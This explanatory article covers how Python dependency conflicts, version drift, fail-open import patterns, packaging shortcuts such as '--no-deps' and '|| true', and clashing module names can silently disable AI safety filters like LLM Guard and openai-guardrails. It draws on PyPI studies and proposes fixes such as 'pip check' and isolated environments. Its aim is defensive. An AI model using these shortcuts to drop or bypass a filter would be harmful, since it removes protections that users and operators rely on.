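# How dependency conflicts and packaging shortcuts disable safety tooling in machine-learning deployments

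## How a safety component gets from a package index into a running service

A safety component is software that filters, scans, redacts, watermarks or blocks for an AI system. Examples include a content filter that checks a chatbot's answers for encouragement of self-harm and a scanner that inspects downloaded model files for malicious code. Much of this software comes as Python packages, which are bundles of code that developers publish on the Python Package Index (PyPI), a free public repository, and that other developers install with a program called pip. Even an accurate component can stop working if its package is missing, is the wrong version, or cannot load because another package has changed. A silent failure occurs when the component does no work and no error stops the service.

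Suppose a chat service is adding a hypothetical filter package, `calmfilter`, which reads each answer from the language model and labels it harmful or harmless.

### Requirements, version ranges and extras

`calmfilter` uses `tokenkit` (also invented) to split text into pieces, and `tokenkit` uses another package for fast arithmetic. `tokenkit` is therefore a direct dependency of `calmfilter`, and the arithmetic package is a transitive dependency, which `calmfilter` needs only because `tokenkit` does. The developer of `calmfilter` lists the direct dependencies in the package's metadata, usually with a version range. The range `tokenkit>=2.4.2,<3.0.0` allows every version from 2.4.2 up to but not including 3.0.0, while `tokenkit==2.3.1` allows only version 2.3.1.

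A version range is partly a guess about releases that did not exist when the developer wrote it. Without an upper bound, it admits every future release, including one that renames a function `calmfilter` relies on. An upper bound keeps such releases out but makes conflicts with other packages more likely. pip's manual page *Dependency Resolution* describes upper bounds as generally discouraged because they complicate dependency management. pip can check whether a version falls within the declared range but not whether the range is right, so a wrong range raises no error at this stage.

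A library uses an optional dependency if it is installed and runs without it otherwise. Users often install optional dependencies through a named "extra", written in square brackets after the package name. DataRobot, a company that sells machine-learning software, ships its moderation library with extras. The plain install includes guards for token counts, cost and ROUGE-1 (a measure of word overlap between texts), along with "NeMo guards". Guards that judge whether an answer is faithful or stays on task need the `llm-eval` extra. The `nemo` extra enables a flow guard built on the NeMo Guardrails toolkit, so an operator has to know which kind of NeMo guard the configuration requires.

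If somebody forgets an extra, pip still reports success, because it has installed everything the command named. DataRobot advises operators who are unsure which guards they use to install the extra called `all`, but this brings in packages that the moderation library never uses at runtime. One of them, `annoy`, requires a C++ compiler and breaks builds in some restricted environments. DataRobot therefore publishes settings for another installer, uv, that exclude eleven packages by making each one conditional on an operating system named "never". This shortcut is reasonable as long as the library does not use those packages, so operators who copy the settings would do well to recheck that at each upgrade.

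### The resolver's choice

The resolver is the part of pip that chooses a version of every package. It has to download packages as it goes to learn what they require. It takes the newest version of `calmfilter`, then the newest permitted version of each dependency, and continues down the tree. When two choices conflict, it backtracks, discarding one and trying another version. The manual illustrates this with a package, `tea`, that needs `spoon` and `cup`. The newest `cup`, 3.22.0, is incompatible with the chosen `spoon`, and the sample output shows pip trying ten older releases of `cup`, down to 3.14.0.

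A dependency conflict occurs when no single version of a package satisfies everything that requires it. Suppose the chat service requires `tokenkit==2.3.1`, but every available version of `calmfilter` requires `tokenkit` 2.4.2 or later. pip stops with a conspicuous error, `ResolutionImpossible`, and prints the clashing requirements.

A developer then has to resolve the conflict. pip's maintainers suggest remedies such as removing unnecessary requirements, loosening version ranges and switching to an alternative package. These are generally sensible, but a developer with a release due may decide that the filter is the easiest requirement to remove, since the chat service still answers questions without it. Or the developer may install the filter with `--no-deps`, which turns off dependency resolution and so removes the error message without fixing the incompatibility.

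Dependency resolution can also cause harm when it succeeds, and this harm is harder to notice. If an old release of `calmfilter` accepts `tokenkit` 2.3.1, and the service sets no minimum version for `calmfilter`, pip can install the old release and finish normally. That release might not detect a category of harmful content, and the only sign that pip chose it would be some extra download lines in a build log.

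Because the resolver picks newer versions when it can, the same install command can produce a different set of packages in June than it did in March. This is called version drift: the installed versions change even though the application's own code does not. Developers can prevent much of it with a lockfile, which records the exact version of every package to install.

### Files on disk and the first import

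pip next unpacks the chosen packages, normally into one directory that they all share. The name that a program uses to import a package need not match its name on PyPI, and two unrelated packages can install files under the same import name. In such a module conflict one package overwrites or hides the other. pip's resolver compares version requirements and does not look for overlapping files, so the installation goes through.

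The chat service then starts, and Python reaches the line `import calmfilter`. According to *The import system*, a chapter of Python's reference manual, Python first checks a cache of modules that the process has already imported. If the name is not there, Python searches a list of locations, creates a module object and runs the package's `__init__.py` file. *Python Import as an Execution Boundary* (Chen and Li, 2026) lists the code that can run during an import: top-level statements, further imports, default values in function definitions, and the start-up routines of compiled extensions. All of this happens before the service calls any of the filter's functions. Importing `calmfilter` also loads `tokenkit` and the arithmetic package, so a fault in either one surfaces at this point.

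By default, a failed import causes a visible error. If Python cannot find the module, it raises a `ModuleNotFoundError`. A module that Python finds but cannot execute should produce an `ImportError`, and any other exception passes up to the code that requested the import. Unless some code catches the exception, the process ends before it serves anyone. Chen and Li collected import bugs from the histories of Python projects and found that 97.6% of those triggered during initialisation stop or disrupt normal execution.

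Because modules are cached, a running service generally keeps using the ones it has already loaded, even if someone upgrades the files on disk. A bad upgrade may therefore have no effect until the next restart, by which time the person who made it may have moved on to other work.

Python 3.15 also lets developers delay loading a module until the program first uses it. *PEP 810* (Galindo Salgado, Méndez Bravo and colleagues, 2025) proposed the `lazy` keyword for this, mainly to make programs start faster. With `lazy import calmfilter`, a service whose filter is missing would start normally and raise the error on the first request that needs the filter. Ordinary imports still load immediately unless a developer turns on lazy loading for the whole program. Developers had already put about 17% of the imports in Python's standard library, excluding tests, inside functions to delay loading.

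### How four lines turn a crash into a missing filter

The protection that Python gives by default disappears if the developer catches the exception. A common pattern for optional dependencies does just that:

```python
try:
    import calmfilter
except ImportError:
    calmfilter = None

def reply(prompt):
    answer = model.generate(prompt)
    if calmfilter is not None and calmfilter.is_harmful(answer):
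        return REFUSAL
    return answer
```

If the import works, the function checks every answer. If the import fails, `calmfilter` becomes `None`, Python's value for "nothing". The condition is then false for every answer, so the function returns the model's output unchecked. The service still starts and writes nothing to its log.

Developers have good reasons to write the first four lines. For example, a plotting library that can export to a rare file format should not crash for users who never need that format. The pattern becomes dangerous when a developer uses it for something the service is supposed to have.

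`except ImportError` also catches more than its author probably intended. `ModuleNotFoundError` is a kind of `ImportError`, so the pattern covers the case where nobody installed the filter. But Python also raises an `ImportError` when `calmfilter` is installed and tries to import a function that a newer `tokenkit` has renamed. The code therefore handles a broken filter the same way as one the operator chose to leave out. If the new `tokenkit` instead causes a `TypeError` while loading, the pattern doesn't catch it and the service crashes, which is better here than running without the filter. `except Exception` would catch the `TypeError` too and prevent that crash.

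The `lazy` keyword does not make this pattern worse, because Python rejects it inside `try` blocks. Real Python explains that this rule prevents a deferred import from bypassing an `except ImportError` fallback.

### Failing open and failing closed

After a successful import, the service calls the filter on each request. The call can still fail if the filter's own model runs out of memory or takes too long. If nothing catches the resulting exception, the user typically gets an error page. If the developer has caught it, the code after the `except` line determines what the user sees. A service fails open if it lets a request through when a check cannot run, and fails closed if it refuses the request.

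Failing open can be a documented design. Azure OpenAI, Microsoft's hosted service for OpenAI models, runs prompts and answers through a set of classifiers. According to Microsoft's *Content filtering overview*, if this system is down or too slow, the request completes without filtering and returns HTTP status 200, the code for success. The response then includes an error object in the `content_filter_results` field, with the message "The contents are not filtered". By contrast, a prompt that the filter blocks produces an HTTP 400 error, which is hard to miss. Microsoft advises developers to look for the error object, but an application that reads only the answer text will treat an unchecked answer like a checked one.

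A failure at start-up can disable a safety check for much longer than one request. AWS's *CVE-2026-16584* (2026), a security bulletin published in July 2026, describes such a flaw in a server that lets AI assistants run commands on a customer's Amazon Web Services account. Customers can give the server a policy that denies or gates certain operations. The server, a Python package, loads the data for enforcing this policy when it starts. In the affected versions, if loading failed, the server skipped the policy check until the process ended, unless the customer had enabled its fail-closed modes. One workaround was to restart the server once the network connection was healthy again. The permissions attached to the customer's credentials still applied, which limited the damage. OSV's *PYSEC-2026-3549* (2026), the flaw's entry in a public vulnerability database, rates it as high severity.

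MITRE, an American non-profit organisation, includes both mistakes in its catalogue of software weaknesses. *CWE-455* covers programs that carry on after a security-relevant error during initialisation. The entry describes the problem as under-studied, with published examples hard to find, so the number of known cases is probably a poor guide to how common it is. The broader *CWE-636* covers failing open in general. According to the entry, this weakness typically comes from a wish to "fail functional", meaning to keep the product working and so limit administration and support costs. The wish is understandable, since a chat service that fails closed goes down whenever its filter does.

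The classic argument for accepting that drawback comes from Jerome Saltzer and Michael Schroeder, who in 1975 set out eight design principles for protecting information in computers. One of them, fail-safe defaults, holds that a system should refuse access unless it finds a reason to permit it. *A Contemporary Look at Saltzer and Schroeder’s 1975 Design Principles* illustrates the principle with a shop's emergency exit, which nobody can open from outside. Saltzer and Schroeder reasoned that a broken mechanism for granting permission tends to refuse people who should get in, and they complain, whereas a broken mechanism for identifying what to forbid tends to let everything through, which may go unnoticed in normal use.

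That argument was about access to stored information, but it also fits content filters well. A filter picks out what to forbid, and the `reply` function above releases every answer that the filter has not flagged. A version that fails closed would release an answer only if the filter had returned the verdict "harmless".

### Why silence is worse for a filter than for a feature

If a missing package disables translation in the chat service, users will soon report it, but a missing filter gives most users nothing to report. A working filter doesn't change most answers, so the service behaves the same without it on ordinary traffic. A dashboard that counts blocked answers shows none, just as it would if every request were harmless. Some of the users who do get a harmful answer were trying to get one, and they have little reason to report it.

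To illustrate how long a disabled filter could go unnoticed, suppose a working one flags one answer in a thousand, independently of the others. The chance that it flags nothing in *n* answers is 0.999<sup>*n*</sup>, or about 37% for 1,000 answers and about 5% for 3,000. An operator who watches the count would need roughly 3,000 answers before a zero began to look suspicious, and roughly 30,000 if harmful answers were ten times rarer. A quiet internal tool might take months to produce that many. An invisible watermark on generated images provides no count of blocked answers to watch, and users can't see whether it is there.

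## What studies of PyPI found about dependency conflicts

The conflict over `tokenkit` in the chat-service example is hypothetical, but researchers have collected hundreds of real conflicts. They sampled Python packages in general, or machine-learning projects, so applying their results to safety components requires inference. The oldest counts are also based on a resolver that pip's maintainers have since replaced.

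### Conflicts under pip's old resolver

Ying Wang, Wen and colleagues (2020) published the first empirical study, *Watchman*. They searched for "dependency conflict" and "dependency hell" in five years of issue reports (July 2014 to July 2019) from 1,596 popular, well-maintained open-source projects that other projects use as libraries. They kept a report only if it explained the cause and the developers had fixed the problem or agreed on a fix, which left 235 conflicts in 124 projects.

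New releases of other packages on PyPI triggered 211 of the 235 conflicts, about 90%, so in these cases version drift made the build fail. For instance, the downloader `gallery-dl` accepted any version of the networking package `urllib3` from 1.16 onwards except 1.24.1. It also needed `requests`, which required `urllib3` below 1.25. Builds worked until `urllib3` 1.25.0 came out on 18 April 2019. The old resolver then chose 1.25.0 because it was the newest version that `gallery-dl` itself allowed, but it exceeded the limit set by `requests`.

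In 139 of these cases, a project's own requirement conflicted with that of a dependency, as in this example. In the other 72, two dependencies had conflicting requirements. One project used both `rasa`, a chatbot framework that had just started to require exactly `requests` 2.22.0, and Amazon's `sagemaker`, which required a version below 2.21.0. The remaining 24 of the 235 conflicts involved something already on the developer's machine, such as an old copy of NumPy or the wrong version of Python.

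The researchers also looked for early signs of conflicts. In 59 cases, a package had restricted a widely used library to specific versions. In 67, the installed version was just below an upper bound that another package had set, so the next release was likely to exceed it.

Developers repaired the conflicts as follows:

| Repair | Conflicts |
|---|---|
| Change the version range of a direct dependency | 98 |
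| Get the developers of an upstream package to change theirs | 51 |
| Upgrade or downgrade the direct dependency that brought in the clash | 27 |
| Add the disputed package as a direct dependency, in a range that suits both sides | 16 |
| Upgrade or downgrade development tools | 12 |
| Drop the project's own requirement and use the copy another dependency brings in | 8 |
| Install into an isolated environment | 8 |
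| Pin the disputed package to one version | 9 |
| Other workarounds | 6 |

None of the named repairs gives up the function that the package provided. This is only weak evidence that a developer with a release due won't remove the filter to clear an error, because the sample consists of library maintainers who discussed a conflict in public. It is very unlikely to include a team that deletes a package from a private deployment, since that team has no reason to file an issue about it.

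### What backtracking changed

pip 20.3, released after *Watchman* appeared, introduced the backtracking resolver. Chao Wang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *smartPip*, went back to the conflicts that the earlier team had collected or reported and managed to reproduce 82 of those caused by new releases on PyPI. The new resolver found a working set of versions for 58 of them (71%). In one project pip abandoned a search that had grown too long. Otherwise the failures came from requirements that no combination of versions could meet, and these still need the repairs in the table.

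The 90% figure is therefore out of date. Most of the conflicts behind it would probably no longer stop a build, but pip can avoid a conflict by selecting a much older version of a package. For example, `ltiauthenticator`, a login plug-in for the notebook server JupyterHub, required version 2 of the package `oauthlib` and JupyterHub 0.8 or later. The newest JupyterHub, 2.2.2, needed `oauthlib` 3.0 or later, so pip worked backwards, downloading 19 versions of JupyterHub before selecting 0.9.6.

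That release was acceptable because it declared no version range for `oauthlib`, although nobody had shown that the two worked together. The old resolver would have reported an error, whereas the new one installed a much older server, just as it could install an outdated `calmfilter`.

Backtracking is also slow because pip downloads candidates it doesn't need, an average of 20 per project in the cases it solved. *SMTpip* (2026) still cites this as a reason to compute versions from a stored graph of requirements instead.

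Both of pip's resolvers handle conflicts with already installed packages the same way. Chao Wang and colleagues could not recreate the original developers' machines, so they simulated them by drawing 100,000 random pairs of PyPI projects and treating one project in each pair as already installed. A conflict arose in 2,508 pairs. In such a conflict, pip replaces the version of the shared dependency that the installed project needs with the version that the new project needs. It then prints a message that the installed project is now incompatible, but does not undo the change.

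The package installed earlier is therefore the one at risk. If a build script installs the filter first and a reporting tool later, the filter may end up with the wrong dependency. Giving each project its own virtual environment, a separate directory of installed packages, prevented these conflicts.

### Packages that install but cannot import what they need

Both of those studies compare declared version ranges with one another. *Less is More?* (Peng, Gao and colleagues, 2023) examined whether the declarations themselves are right. Its tool, PyConf, tried to install each of 338,069 releases of 8,282 popular libraries in a fresh container. It then compared the installed versions with the declared ranges and ran the source code's import statements for outside packages.

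About 90% of the releases installed properly, but only 39% passed every check. PyConf found potential problems in 183,864 releases (54%) and detected 68% of the problems only when it ran the imports. Pip could not satisfy the requirements of 6,318 releases during installation, under 2% of the total. *PyPitfall* (2025) also describes such infeasible requirements. The largest group, 142,521 releases, imported a package that their requirements did not list.

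The 54% figure overstates how much of PyPI is broken in ordinary use, because PyConf tests every source file, including files that most users never load. For example, one release of the library `claripy` imports an undeclared package, `celery`, in a file used only for remote tasks, so Peng and colleagues classify the problem as non-fatal. In a safety library, though, a rarely loaded file could contain the detector an operator relies on.

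PyConf may also miss the failure that matters most here. When a `try` block offers several alternatives, PyConf passes the block if any branch works. The fallback that sets `calmfilter` to `None` would probably pass, because that branch contains no import that could fail.

Dependency declarations can also become outdated. PFRL, a reinforcement-learning library, accepted any version of the package `gym` newer than 0.9.7. pip installed 0.26.2 and reported no conflict, but `gym` had removed the `Monitor` class in version 0.23.0, and PFRL crashed when it tried to use that class.

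The paper's best-known figure, 65%, comes from a second experiment and is easy to misread. The researchers sampled 5,000 releases that had passed all of PyConf's checks, so each worked with its own declared requirements. They then used three tools to infer the requirements from the source code. The best tool, PyEGo, produced a working environment for 65.0% of the releases. The figure measures how well a tool can reconstruct missing requirements, not how many PyPI packages work.

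When Peng and colleagues supplied the correct Python version, PyEGo had a 60.7% success rate. Among the failures, they counted 823 dependency conflicts during installation, 597 cases of a missing package that the code imports directly, and 147 cases of a missing module needed further down the dependency chain. One cause is that import names are ambiguous, and even a project's own file can have the same name as a package on PyPI. PyEGo's database also covered only the 10,000 most popular packages, out of more than 471,000. An operator who used such a tool to rebuild a lost requirements file could easily end up without a little-known safety package.

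The two research groups give conflicting advice on version ranges. Peng and colleagues attribute 74% of configuration problems to requirements that are missing or too loose, and urge library developers to allow only versions they have verified. Ying Wang and colleagues list exact pins in common libraries as a warning sign, because every downstream project inherits them. Both groups seem right about the problem they measured, since loose ranges can break code and tight ones can cause conflicts.

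The tight range seems better on the whole for a safety library, because a conflict at installation is at least visible. But the conflict also gives a hurried developer a reason to leave the library out.

### Crashes and wrong answers in machine-learning projects

*PCREQ* (Lei, Xiao and colleagues, 2025) tested how far an operator can rely on pip's messages, using 34 deep-learning projects. For each of 2,095 upgrades, the researchers built a clean environment from the project's original requirements, upgraded one library to a specific version, and ran the project. Pip installs a version requested this way even if it reports a conflict, so they could run the project whether or not pip reported one.

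| | Project ran | Project crashed |
|---|---|---|
| pip reported no error | 1,587 | 368 |
| pip reported a conflict | 102 | 38 |

A reported conflict only weakly predicted a crash. Projects crashed in 27% of the cases with a reported conflict and 19% of those without. Of the 406 crashes, 368 (91%) followed an upgrade that pip had completed without reporting a problem. In 195 of them, the incompatibility was between two libraries, not in the project's own code. For example, an old release of the machine-learning library scikit-learn tried to import a function that a newer SciPy had removed, so Python raised an `ImportError`, the exception that the optional-dependency pattern discards.

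These percentages are not the odds for a typical upgrade, because the researchers tried successive versions of each library up to July 2024. One removed function can cause a crash in every later version and be counted many times. The researchers also recorded only crashes, so some of the 1,689 runs that finished may have produced wrong results.

An upgrade can change how code behaves without raising an error. *Breaking Changes in Software Ecosystems* (2026), a literature review, gives the example of scikit-learn 0.22, which changed the default value of the `gamma` setting. Code that relied on the default kept running without an exception but behaved differently. A toxicity classifier trained with that default could produce different classifications after an upgrade, and its developer would find out only from a test that checked them.

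*Demystifying Dependency Bugs in Deep Learning Stack* (Huang, Chen and colleagues, 2022) examined 446 reported dependency bugs, 326 from the question-and-answer site Stack Overflow and 120 from GitHub. About half (226) appeared as ordinary programming errors, such as a missing module or function. Another 173 appeared as errors or anomalies specific to deep learning. Most of the bugs in these two groups caused crashes.

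The researchers classed only 23 bugs (5.2%) as behaviour anomalies, such as abnormal accuracy or unexpected return values. Another 10 (2.2%) involved abnormal or mismatched data, and 6 (1.3%) produced a warning.

The bugs were often hard to trace. Developers introduced 91% of them while setting up the environment, but more than half appeared only during development. In 227 cases, the component that showed the symptom was not the one that caused it.

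Newer data on large language models (LLMs) show a much larger share of incorrect output. *Why Does the LLM Stop Computing* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) analysed 705 failures that users of the open models DeepSeek, Llama and Qwen had reported on GitHub before late April 2025. It attributed 229 to dependencies and incompatibilities, a category that also includes unsupported operating systems and mismatched GPU software. Of these 229 failures, 149 were crashes, 67 (29%) produced incorrect output, 9 made the model slow and 4 made it hang.

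The two teams used different categories and sources, so the difference between about 5% and 29% does not show that silent failures have become more common. Much of the incorrect output in the newer sample was also obvious. In one case, an updated tokenizer, which splits text into the units a model reads, was incompatible with the serving program vLLM, and the answers were malformed.

The fault might be harder to notice in a filter built on the same software. Garbled input tends to make a chatbot produce garbled text, but a classifier can still return a normal-looking "harmless" label. This is an inference from how the two kinds of program report their results, and neither team tested it.

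Both samples also include only problems that somebody noticed and wrote about, and the Stack Overflow posts had to have an accepted answer. Both percentages therefore probably understate how often a dependency problem leads to wrong behaviour.

### From general packages to safety libraries

No published study appears to have measured dependency conflicts in safety libraries as a group. The closest work is about tools for testing models, which do not protect a running service.

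In *Benchmark of Benchmarks*, Chu, Shen and colleagues (2026) tried to run 31 benchmarks that test LLMs for hallucination and for weakness against jailbreaks and prompt injection (two ways of getting round a model's restrictions or instructions). Two researchers independently attempted each available repository, with a four-hour limit. Only 39% of the 31 benchmarks ran without changes, or about half of the 24 that had code. Mismatched package versions were one of the two most common obstacles. For example, some benchmarks asked for OpenAI's Python library without naming a version, and version 1.0 broke code written for earlier ones.

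Poor maintenance is a related risk. *Sustainability of Open-Source Machine Learning Robustness Assessment Tools* (Owotogbe, Kumara and colleagues, 2026) examined 28 tools that test how models cope with hostile or unusual inputs. On 21 January 2026, 22 of them had gone at least 180 days without a change to their main code, one was archived, and five were active. Tools that have not changed recently can still work, and the study did not test whether these did. But such tools have to stay compatible with frameworks such as PyTorch, as does a safety library built on PyTorch.

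Without direct measurements, an operator can still consider what makes a particular safety library more or less prone to conflicts than the average package. The number of dependencies it shares with the rest of the service probably matters most. In the simulation by Chao Wang and colleagues, 2.1% of pairs with one to five libraries in common had a conflict, compared with 21.9% of those with 21 to 50 and 24.1% of those with more than 50. A filter that runs its own neural classifier may need many of the same large packages as the chat model it guards. Because the pairs were random, some of the increase may reflect other traits of large projects, such as stricter requirements.

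Packages with compiled code have requirements that pip's resolver does not fully check. They may work only with certain versions of Python, the graphics driver, or CUDA, Nvidia's software for running computations on its chips. Huang and colleagues traced 94 of the 446 bugs they studied (21%) at least partly to the layer that contains the driver and CUDA, and developers fixed 30 by rebuilding a dependency from source. These problems can affect a classifier that runs on a graphics chip, but not a redactor that finds phone numbers with text patterns in plain Python.

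Tight pins can help or hurt, depending on whether the filter's developers maintain them. Conflicts should be short-lived if the developers test new releases and update the pins promptly. If they stop, the rest of the service will eventually need newer versions than the pins allow, and somebody will have to choose between upgrading the service and keeping the filter.

By these criteria, a keyword filter with no dependencies is much less exposed to conflicts than the average package, and a neural content filter with dozens of pinned dependencies is probably more exposed. An operator can reduce the neural filter's exposure by running it as a separate service in its own environment, so that its packages don't have to be compatible with the chat service's. Every check then becomes a network call, and someone has to decide what happens when that call fails.

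## Safety libraries that cannot share an environment

LLM Guard, a Python library from the security company Protect AI, scans a language model's inputs and outputs for personal data, leaked passwords, toxic language and prompt injection. Several of its scanners are neural classifiers that run on PyTorch (the package `torch`) and `transformers`, Hugging Face's library for loading language models. The model server vLLM uses the same two packages, so running LLM Guard and vLLM in one environment requires package versions that work with both.

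### The requirements side by side

The table compares LLM Guard's requirements, taken from a mid-2024 copy of Protect AI's *pyproject.toml*, the file that declares them, with those that vLLM (2026) published for version 0.21.0 in May 2026. The figures for the third library, Detoxify, a toxicity classifier from the company Unitary, come from Unitary's *detoxify 0.5.2* (2024).

| | LLM Guard, mid-2024 | Detoxify 0.5.2 | vLLM 0.21.0 | Suits LLM Guard and vLLM |
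|---|---|---|---|---|
| `torch` | 2.0.1 to 2.3.0 | 1.7.0 or later | exactly 2.11.0 | none |
| `transformers` | exactly 4.39.3 | any | 4.56.0 or later, except 5.0 to 5.4 and 5.5.0 | none |
| `tiktoken` | 0.5 up to but not including 0.8 | not needed | 0.6.0 or later | 0.6 and 0.7 |
| `regex` | exactly 2024.5.15 | not needed | any | 2024.5.15 |
| Python | 3.9 to 3.11 | 3.7 or later | 3.10 to 3.14 | 3.10 and 3.11 |

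These versions of LLM Guard and vLLM cannot be installed in the same environment. Together they require a `torch` version that is both no newer than 2.3.0 and exactly 2.11.0, and their `transformers` requirements also conflict. A pip command that requests both packages at these versions fails with `ResolutionImpossible`.

The comparison is a little unfair, because the two sets of requirements are about two years apart. LLM Guard's last release, 0.3.16, came out on 19 May 2025, according to pepy.tech's download statistics page, *llm-guard*. Ben, who writes for Grepture, which sells a competing product, reports in *LLM Guard Is Archived* that the library pins specific versions of the Hugging Face packages. A release can only pin a version that already exists, and `transformers` 4.56.0 came out in August 2025. So if release 0.3.16 pins `transformers` exactly, the pinned version must be older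 than 4.56.0, and the library cannot share an environment with vLLM 0.21.0.

Protect AI is unlikely to fix this, because the project's repository became read-only on 9 July 2026. But the library has been widely used. In one 30-day period after version 0.3.16 became the latest release, pepy.tech counted 269,747 downloads, though automated builds probably made many of them.

A team that doesn't specify versions might never see the conflict, because pip could backtrack to an old vLLM, perhaps one from the 0.9 series of mid-2025, which vLLM's *Previous Releases* pairs with `transformers` below 4.54.0. The build would then succeed with a model server more than a year old. Setting a minimum version for vLLM makes the conflict show up as an error again.

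Detoxify has the opposite problem. Its dependency ranges have no upper bounds, so pip will install version 0.5.2 alongside vLLM 0.21.0 without reporting a conflict. But Unitary released 0.5.2 in February 2024, long before PyTorch 2.11, and its *Detoxify* page did not announce an update for PyTorch 2.11 until October 2026. The older release may already have worked with PyTorch 2.11, but pip could not check this, so an operator would have had to test it.

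Comparing two packages' direct requirements can also miss conflicts involving indirect dependencies. Red Hat's *TerraKit and vLLM transformers dependency conflict*, a bug report rated critical, describes one between vLLM and TerraKit, a package for geospatial data. TerraKit needed `huggingface-hub` 1.1.4 or later, while the `transformers` version that vLLM used needed a `huggingface-hub` version below 1.0. Although TerraKit is not a safety library, a safety filter that downloads its classifier from Hugging Face could have the same conflict.

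### Why vLLM insists on one version of PyTorch

Even a small departure from an exact version pin can be unsafe. In *Hard prereq on Torch 2.9.0*, a thread on vLLM's user forum, someone with PyTorch 2.9.1 asked whether they could safely bypass a pin to 2.9.0 by using `--no-deps` or editing the package's metadata. The answer was no, because vLLM includes compiled GPU code that is closely tied to a particular PyTorch version. In a similar thread, *Hard dependency on Torch 2.9.0?*, someone gave the slightly milder warning that changing the pin before building vLLM was not guaranteed to work.

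vLLM's developers do support one way round the pin. As PyTorch recounts, they added a script called `use_existing_torch.py` in September 2024, mainly for machines on which the standard install picked up an unsuitable PyTorch. It deletes the PyTorch requirements from vLLM's source files, so that people can build vLLM against a copy they have installed themselves. This can work because the compiled code then matches the installed PyTorch. It probably wouldn't help with LLM Guard, since vLLM 0.21.0 would have to build against a PyTorch about two years older than the one its developers chose.

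### Four shortcuts

The most innocent-looking shortcut is to split the installation into two commands:

```
pip install llm-guard
pip install vllm
```

Each command works by itself, but the second replaces `torch` and `transformers` with the versions vLLM requires. pip prints an "ERROR" message about this but still exits with status 0 (success), so an automated build continues.

The image now contains LLM Guard with dependency versions outside its declared ranges. It might work anyway, since a conflict reported by pip only weakly predicts a crash. It might also import properly and fail later, when the service first uses a particular scanner.

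If the team runs the commands in the opposite order, the package versions LLM Guard requires replace the ones vLLM requires. vLLM's compiled code then probably fails to load, and the model server doesn't start. Somebody will notice within minutes, and an obvious fix is to swap the two commands, which repairs the server but breaks the filter.

The team installs vLLM normally, then installs LLM Guard with `--no-deps`, which adds only LLM Guard's own files and leaves vLLM with the versions it needs. But the mid-2024 file lists twelve direct dependencies for LLM Guard, and vLLM requires only four of them (`torch`, `transformers`, `regex` and `tiktoken`). The other eight, including the two Presidio packages for finding and masking personal data, are missing unless something else installs them.

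A developer will typically add the missing packages one at a time until the import error goes away. The service then starts, but a scanner that loads its dependencies later may still lack some of them. The `torch` and `transformers` versions are also still wrong.

A build step that ignores errors is worse. Shell scripts often contain lines such as `pip install llm-guard || true`, where `|| true` makes the command report success even if the installation fails. People add it for nonessential packages that fail to install on some machines. If pip can't find compatible versions, it installs nothing, so the image has either no filter or an old copy from the base image. The build log records the error, but few people read it after a successful build.

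Some scripts install a requirements file line by line and skip any line that fails. They also have the earlier problem with sequential commands, because each line can overwrite packages that a previous line installed.

Finally, the team can drop the library. If the code still has an unguarded `import llm_guard`, the service crashes at start-up and someone has to decide what to do. If the import sits in a `try` block that catches the error, deleting one line from the requirements file turns off the filter. A reviewer could spot the deletion, but the finished image is normal apart from the missing filter.

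pip has a command, `pip check`, that compares the declared requirements of all installed packages with the versions present. It exits with an error status if a dependency is missing or outside its range. Adding it as the last step of a build would catch the two-command install and the `--no-deps` install.

`pip check` would not catch the other two shortcuts if they left no copy of the filter behind, because it has no list of what the service is supposed to contain. It also does not check for forgotten extras. For teams that use `--no-deps` deliberately, the command will fail on every build, and it has no option to exempt one known conflict. I expect many of these teams would remove the check.

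### Giving the filter its own environment

The sound solution is to run the filter separately from the model server. *LLM Guard* (Cankurt) notes that the library can run as a standalone API server, so it can have its own container and receive text from the chat service over HTTP. A simpler option is to run the filter as a separate process in the same container, with its own virtual environment.

Traefik's *Building multi vendor AI safety pipelines* lists network latency and an additional dependency as drawbacks of running Presidio as an external service. The latency is probably minor for neural scanners. Ben puts each model-based LLM Guard scanner at 100 milliseconds to several seconds, whereas a call between two machines in the same data centre usually takes a few milliseconds at most. The call could take longer than the scan if the scanner only matches text patterns.

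Memory may matter more, because the filter needs its own copy of PyTorch in memory as well as on disk, and vLLM reserves most of a GPU's memory by default. The team has to lower vLLM's share, buy another GPU, or run the filter more slowly on a CPU.

A separate service can also start before it is ready to filter. In April 2024, Protect AI added lazy loading to LLM Guard's API server, which lets models load when the first request arrives. The server starts faster this way, but a model that cannot load causes no error until that request. For a safety component, loading the models at start-up seems well worth the slower start.

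Isolation also doesn't keep the software up to date. A container can keep LLM Guard running on its old pinned dependencies for years, while the library gets no security fixes and nobody retrains its detection models. This gives a team time to find a replacement, but the team may be tempted to put off the search.

### Two libraries called `guardrails`

Version conflicts at least show up in package metadata. A module conflict can break a safety library while every declared requirement is satisfied.

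OpenAI publishes `openai-guardrails`, a PyPI package of safety checks for applications built on language models. Its source code is in a folder called `guardrails`, so programs import it under that name, as in `from guardrails import GuardrailsOpenAI`. According to OpenAI's *Quickstart*, a check that fails to run counts by default as not triggered. An unrelated package, `guardrails-ai`, validates the output of language models. Programs import it under the same name, usually with `from guardrails import Guard`.

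`guardrails-ai` and `openai-guardrails` both install their files in a directory called `guardrails`, and both include an `__init__.py` there. A team could end up with both packages by trying one after the other, or by using one and then installing a tool that depends on the other. If `guardrails-ai` is already installed when pip installs `openai-guardrails`, the new `__init__.py` overwrites the old one. Files that exist in only one package stay where they are, so the directory becomes a mixture of the two.

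Importing `GuardrailsOpenAI` now works, but importing `Guard` raises an `ImportError`. A `try` block that treats the library as optional will catch this error, and the service will run without its validator. Yet `pip list` shows both packages, `pip check` reports no problems, and a plain `import guardrails` succeeds.

Uninstalling one of them makes things worse, because pip deletes every file on its list for that package, including the shared `__init__.py` that now belongs to the other package. Python treats a directory without that file as a "namespace package", so `import guardrails` still succeeds but returns a nearly empty module. The reliable fix is to uninstall both packages and reinstall the one the service needs.

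### How common module conflicts are

In *ModuleGuard*, Zhu, Xu and colleagues (2024) studied this problem across PyPI. They began with 97 reports of module conflicts, 78 from GitHub and 19 from Stack Overflow. In 64, two unrelated packages clashed, as the two `guardrails` packages do. In 21, a module had the same name as one in Python's standard library, and in 12, packages in a single project's dependency tree clashed.

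One of the reports involved `jwt` and `pyjwt`, which both install `jwt/exceptions.py`. Another concerned an upgrade of the automation tool Ansible. pip installed the new version's dependencies before uninstalling the old version, which can delete newly installed files, and Ansible ended up with files missing.

To measure the problem at scale, the researchers wrote a tool that predicts which files a package would install, without installing it. It was right for about 96% of the packages they tested. They then ran it on 4.2 million package releases, covering PyPI as of March 2023.

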